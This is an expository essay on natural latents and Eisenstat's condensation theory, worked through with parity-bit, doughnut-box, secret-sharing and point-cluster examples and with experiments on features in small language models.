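Bob divides the same data into A and (B,C), and his natural latent is A. He can read it from his first observable or compute it from the second as B xor C, and given A, his first observable is fixed. Alice's latent, C, is independent of A, even though she and Bob agree on every probability and both latents have zero error. The translation theorem doesn't apply because Bob's latent does not mediate between Alice's observables. Given A, the bits B and C still determine each other, which leaves one bit of dependence.

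When the three bits are separate observables, strong redundancy requires a latent to be a function of A alone and also of B alone. A and B are independent, so only a constant qualifies. A constant has a mediation error of 1 bit, because the individual entropies of the three bits sum to 3 bits and their joint entropy is 2 bits.

Allowing small errors doesn't make a natural latent possible. Suppose each bit alone leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about Λ. Any two of the bits are independent, so the information they separately give about Λ adds up to at most H(Λ), and H(Λ) is therefore at most 2ε. By the same reasoning, Λ can reduce the dependence between the three bits by at most half its own entropy, so the mediation error is at least 1 − ε. Every latent therefore has a mediation error or a deterministic redundancy error of at least half a bit.

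Under weak redundancy, the whole state qualifies, because any two bits determine it and the complete data always mediate.

| Observables | Natural latent | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A constant | 0 |
| (A,B) and C | C | 1 |
| A and (B,C) | A | 1 |
| B and (A,C) | B | 1 |
| A, B and C, strong redundancy | None | |
| A, B and C, weak redundancy | The whole state | 2 |

All six rows describe the same data. Even the first row leaves nothing out, because C is a function of A and B.

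### Between weak and strong redundancy

The weak natural latent of the three bits is the complete data, so it summarises nothing. No smaller latent is an exact mediator, because any exact mediator determines the complete data.

Everyday concepts often fall between the two forms of redundancy. In the discussion under *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, a post by Wentworth and Lorell, one reader considered a dog as a collection of atoms. A single atom could just as easily belong to a cat or an elephant, so strong redundancy fails. The reply was that weak redundancy is too weak, since we can remove far more than one atom and still recognise the dog. A better condition might require that most random samples of, say, 2% of the atoms are enough to identify the dog. One would then hope to prove that the atoms are nearly independent given "dog".

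The simplest version of this fails for constructions like the parity rule. For example, Adi Shamir's 1979 scheme for secret sharing, a technique from cryptography, can encode a secret in 1,000 numbers of about 10 bits each, so that any 20 of them reveal the secret and any 19 reveal nothing about it. The secret is a poor mediator because, given the secret, any 19 of the numbers determine all the rest, which makes the mediation error about 9,800 bits.

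The reply under the post suggested that limiting the size of each variable might exclude such cases, because the construction behind the suggestion needed variables with exponentially large entropy. Shamir's scheme needs only 10 bits per variable, so the limit would have to be below that to exclude it.

### Doughnuts from three boxes

A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's December 2023 post described three boxes of doughnuts that arrive at an office every day. Each doughnut is either big or small and either vanilla or chocolate. All three boxes have the same ratio of big to small, but only boxes 1 and 2 have the same ratio of vanilla to chocolate. The reader asked whether this extra similarity prevents a natural latent.

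In a simpler version, a baker tosses one coin each morning for the size of all the doughnuts, a second for the flavour in boxes 1 and 2, and a third for the flavour in box 3. The observables are one doughnut from each box. Size is the most we can learn no matter which doughnut we look at, but given the size, the first two doughnuts still share a flavour, so the mediation error is 1 bit. If we add that flavour to the latent, the latent mediates, but we can't learn that flavour from the third doughnut. So no exact natural latent exists under strong redundancy. Under weak redundancy, the size and the flavour in boxes 1 and 2 together are a natural latent, because if we leave out any one doughnut, at least one from box 1 or 2 remains, and it shows both.

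Another reader proposed splitting each doughnut into its size and its flavour. Size is then an exact natural latent over the three sizes, and the flavours become part of the rest of the world. The flavours in boxes 1 and 2 have a natural latent of their own. People often classify things this way, grouping a billiard ball with a planet by shape but not by material.

The first reader had also noticed that the boxes never contain a tennis ball. The boxes have this in common, but a fact that never varies has zero entropy, so adding it to a latent changes nothing.

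### Can a choice of division produce any latent?

The second reader worried that the proposed repair would let us split the observables however we like, so we could search for a split that produces a natural latent even when the objects are unrelated.

The danger is real because the definition allows observables to overlap. As a result, every function g of the data is an exact natural latent for some division. If the first observable is all the data and the second is the value of g, then g satisfies both conditions exactly, by the same argument as for Alice's C.

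The same reader imagined testing an algorithm by giving it 1,000 trees, from which it should produce the concept of a tree. If given 200 each of car tyres, trees, hydrogen atoms, wallpapers and philosophy papers instead, it should find no concept that covers them all. But almost everything is slightly correlated, so an unrestricted search would find something. One could reject a split that keeps only a tiny share of the objects' information, although this requires choosing a threshold.

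Wentworth's appeal to the locality of physics would rule out such a search. Causes act locally and an agent's sensors are in particular places, so each observable should be the state of a small region of space and time. The regions can vary in size, but he expects locality to settle most of what agents need to agree on. Locality excludes the trick with g because a quantity computed from all the data is not the state of one region.

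In an example from critics of his earlier work, two particles on a line are always on the same side of the origin. Suppose a coin flip decides the side, and each particle's distance from the origin is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If the observables are the two positions, the side is an exact natural latent. Physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the signed distance between the particles instead. These two numbers have 0.44 bits of mutual information, but their only exact redund is a constant, so they have no exact natural latent. Locality favours the positions here too, because each position belongs to one place, while the centre of mass depends on both particles.

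One critic was not convinced by the appeal to locality. The centre of mass is a reasonable variable for describing many particles, and many small changes of variables, each involving only a few neighbours, can combine into one that involves every particle. Locality also doesn't help with the doughnuts, since a doughnut's size and flavour are in the same place. If the three parity bits are equally far apart, locality gives no reason to group A with B rather than with C.

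#### Divisions that lead to the same latent

Relabelling the values of a single observable doesn't change which latents are natural. Merging observables that already have a strong natural latent preserves it, because any group of them still determines the latent and separate groups are still independent given it. In the card game with three envelopes, for instance, the colour is still the natural latent if we treat the first two envelopes as one observable. In the approximate case, merging can't increase either error. The parity bits behave differently because they have no strong natural latent before merging.

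*Natural Latents: The Concepts* illustrates this stability with the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet. Tiny magnets on a large grid point up or down, and each tends to align with its neighbours. If this tendency is strong enough, most magnets point the same way. Any large patch then reveals the majority direction, and distant patches are nearly independent given that direction. Single magnets don't work as observables, because neighbours influence one another directly. But many different choices of distant patches give the same latent. If the tendency is weak, distant patches are nearly independent anyway, and the latent is a constant.

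#### Agreeing on a division, or searching for one

For translation, Wentworth and Lorell assume only that the agents can agree on some division, which need not be uniquely correct. If Bob also considers Alice's division into (A,B) and C, and has a latent that mediates there, he can compute her C. His original latent isn't enough. A latent that mediates in both his division and hers would have to determine both A and C, and therefore the whole state.

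This is a good defence of the theorem, but it doesn't explain why people have the concepts they do. If Alice and Bob both adopt the division based on some arbitrary g, the theorem guarantees only that they share an arbitrary concept.

Another proposal is to compute the natural latents for many divisions and keep the most useful ones. This needs a measure of usefulness beyond the errors alone. The division based on g always has zero error, and the three ways of splitting the parity bits into two groups tie on both error and entropy. The search is also large, since twenty variables can be split into two groups in 524,287 ways, even if the groups can't overlap.

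For concepts such as "dog", Wentworth and Lorell compare the search to clustering. A typical clustering algorithm starts with a guess about which objects belong together, then alternates between computing each cluster's typical properties and reassigning objects to the clusters that fit them best. Each step uses the other's result, but the process usually has only a few stable outcomes. Wentworth and Lorell expect dogs to form a cluster whether we compare their genomes or their faces, fur and barks.

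The reader who preferred to start from thermodynamics objected that this only moves the circularity to the choice of properties, since we must already know that fur and barks matter. The post's defender replies that choosing properties is a separate problem, and relies on different choices leading to the same clusters. That works for dogs because so many of their properties go together, but it fails for the doughnuts because sorting by size gives different groups than sorting by flavour.

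A comment under the post suggests using several levels of latents. As with "human", no single natural latent covers all individual trees, because they fall into subgroups such as firs and acacias. But firs can have one latent and acacias another, and "tree" can be a natural latent over the latents for each kind.

### Condensation

Condensation, a theory Sam Eisenstat published in 2025, includes such levels from the start. It assigns a latent to every non-empty subset of the observables, and that subset is the latent's scope. Many of these latents may be constants. The only rule is that the latents whose scope includes an observable must together determine that observable exactly.

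The theory scores a set of latents by how efficiently they answer questions. To answer a question about a group Q of observables, we read every latent whose scope overlaps Q. The simple score is the sum of those latents' entropies. The conditioned score counts only what each latent adds to the ones with larger scopes:

score(Q) = Σ H(ΛS | all ΛT where T strictly contains S),

where the sum runs over every scope S that overlaps Q. The latents we read determine the observables in Q, so the score is at least their joint entropy, H(XQ). A condensation is perfect if the score equals H(XQ) for every Q.

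*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives an example with three words. A coin flip sets the topic to animals or tools, and each word is then one of two from that topic, such as "cat" or "dog" for animals. This is the three-envelope game with a topic instead of a colour. The table shows how many bits we must read to answer each question when there is no shared latent, when the topic's scope is all three words, and when its scope is only words 2 and 3.

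| Question about | Joint entropy | No shared latent | Topic for all three | Topic for words 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one word | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three words | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

In the last column, word 1 can't use the shared topic, so its own latent has to include a second copy of the topic. Any question about word 1 and another word requires both copies.

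Eisenstat proved that a condensation is perfect exactly when each latent is a function of any one observable in its scope alone, and the latents satisfy the Bayes net in which each latent's parents are those whose scopes strictly contain its own. These conditions extend strong redundancy and mediation to many latents. With two observables, a perfect condensation exists exactly when an exact natural latent does, and the natural latent is the one whose scope includes both observables.

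The doughnuts have a perfect condensation. Size has all three boxes as its scope, the first flavour has boxes 1 and 2, and the other flavour has box 3. The condensation includes the division into size and flavour, so we don't have to make it by hand beforehand.

Two perfect condensations of the same observables needn't match latent by latent. For boxes 1 and 2, Alice might record the flavour, while Bob records whether the doughnut is big and chocolate or small and vanilla. These two latents are independent, but anyone who also knows the size can compute each from the other. In general, Eisenstat's agreement theorem guarantees that if we combine a latent with all those whose scopes contain its own, the corresponding combinations in two perfect condensations determine each other.

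The parity bits have no perfect condensation. Any latent shared by two of them would have to be constant, so we would store A, B and C separately and read 3 bits instead of 2 for the whole state. Alternatively, we can store A with scope {A,C} and B with scope {B,C}. Every question then requires reading the minimum number of bits, except C alone, which takes 2 bits instead of 1. Swapping the roles of the bits gives two more condensations of this kind. All four require one extra bit for one question, and the theory gives no reason to prefer any of them. If we merge A and B into one observable, a perfect condensation exists again, with C as the shared latent.

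### Thirty-six points in four clusters

In March 2026, Jeremy Gillen and Daniel C worked out how condensation relates to natural latents. They began with 36 points on a plane, which form four clusters in two groups. Clusters in the same group have nearby centres. All four clusters have roughly the same shape, which is round or stretched along one of two diagonals.

If we model the points as a sequence in which each point depends on all the earlier ones, we have to read the latents for all 36 points to answer a question about the last one. A model that generates the whole picture from a single list of random numbers is worse, because we have to read the entire list to answer any question.

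The better model has one latent for the common shape, two for the groups' centres, four for the clusters' centres and one for each point's remaining variation. Answering a question about one point requires reading only four latents. The score is slightly above the minimum for most questions, because one point reveals its cluster's centre only approximately.

The excess score has a simple formula:

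score(Q) − H(XQ) = D + H(latents read | XQ).

D measures how far the latents we read are, in KL divergence, from the Bayes net that links smaller scopes to larger ones. The other term is the uncertainty about those latents that remains after seeing the observables in Q. For a single natural latent, the two terms correspond to the mediation and redundancy errors.

### From condensations to natural latents and back

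Gillen and Daniel C proved that if the excess score is at most ε for every question, we can construct a weak natural latent over any subset of the observables, with errors of at most ε. The construction collects every latent whose scope includes at least two observables in the subset. If we leave out any one of these observables, each collected latent still has another in its scope. A question about the remaining observables therefore involves reading all the collected latents, and the formula limits the uncertainty about those latents to ε.

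For the three doughnuts, this gives the earlier weak natural latent, which consists of size and the first two boxes' flavour. For boxes 1 and 3 alone, it gives only size.

We get a strong natural latent by keeping only the latents whose scope includes all the chosen observables. This works when the chosen observables have no lower-level structure, meaning that the latents shared by some but not all of them add almost nothing. Boxes 1 and 2 meet this condition, and their natural latent is size and flavour. The three boxes together don't meet it, because only two of them share a flavour. One condensation can therefore contain many natural latents, each for a different group of observables.

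Conversely, any strong natural latent with errors of at most ε gives a condensation with an excess of at most 2ε. To construct it, we make all the observables the latent's scope and store each observable in its own latent. The mediation and redundancy errors each contribute at most ε to the excess. In the exact case, the uniqueness of natural latents then follows from Eisenstat's agreement theorem.

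### Choices that remain

Later in 2026, Eisenstat outlined a less demanding version called almost perfect condensation. It limits the number of latents and requires them to be approximately independent. Each latent must be recoverable from any group that contains more than a chosen number of the observables in its scope, whereas the earlier version required every single observable to reveal all the latents that affect it. In Eisenstat's example, the latents are the biases of many dice, and each observable is the sum of rolls of two of them. Many sums that involve the same die reveal its bias, though a single sum reveals little about either die.

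Eisenstat expects agreement theorems for this version, with a one-to-one match when the latents' scopes are different enough. Otherwise the match may be looser. Suppose Alice and Bob each summarise a long random walk by its position at a few times, then add more times to fill in the detail. If they choose different times, each of Alice's latents may not match any single latent of Bob's, but a few of his positions at nearby times nearly determine it.

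A follow-up by a researcher working with Daniel C showed that if the conditioned score is close enough to its minimum, the new recovery and independence conditions both hold. The converse needs a stronger recovery condition, so requiring a near-minimum score is the stricter test.

The number of observables required for recovery is still a choice, and a count can be misleading because it ignores which observables are used. If the latent is the shape of a region in an image, ten scattered points give more information about it than ten adjacent ones. Eisenstat therefore considers letting the user specify which groups should be sufficient to recover the latent, much as in the redundancy lattice, but would prefer a specification that is itself nearly unique.

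Condensation also gives no method for finding the latents. The number of possible scopes doubles with each observable, so there are about 69 billion for the 36 points.

The user still has to choose the observables. *Elementary Condensation* shows the effect of this choice in small language models, using word positions as observables. It extracts yes-or-no features from a model's internal activity and defines each feature's scope as the positions whose words are correlated with it. The paper compared features on 50,000 openings of children's stories. The features from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe each input with only a few active features, scored better than those from an older statistical method or from random directions. The best feature detected "once upon a time there was a", which carries information about every position.

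On random stretches of web text, every method came within about 0.1 bits of storing each word separately. Kirchner attributes this to the fact that a position such as "third word" is meaningful in a story's opening but not in a random excerpt, and suggests that grammatical units might be better observables for such excerpts. The experiments didn't test whether two good condensations agree.
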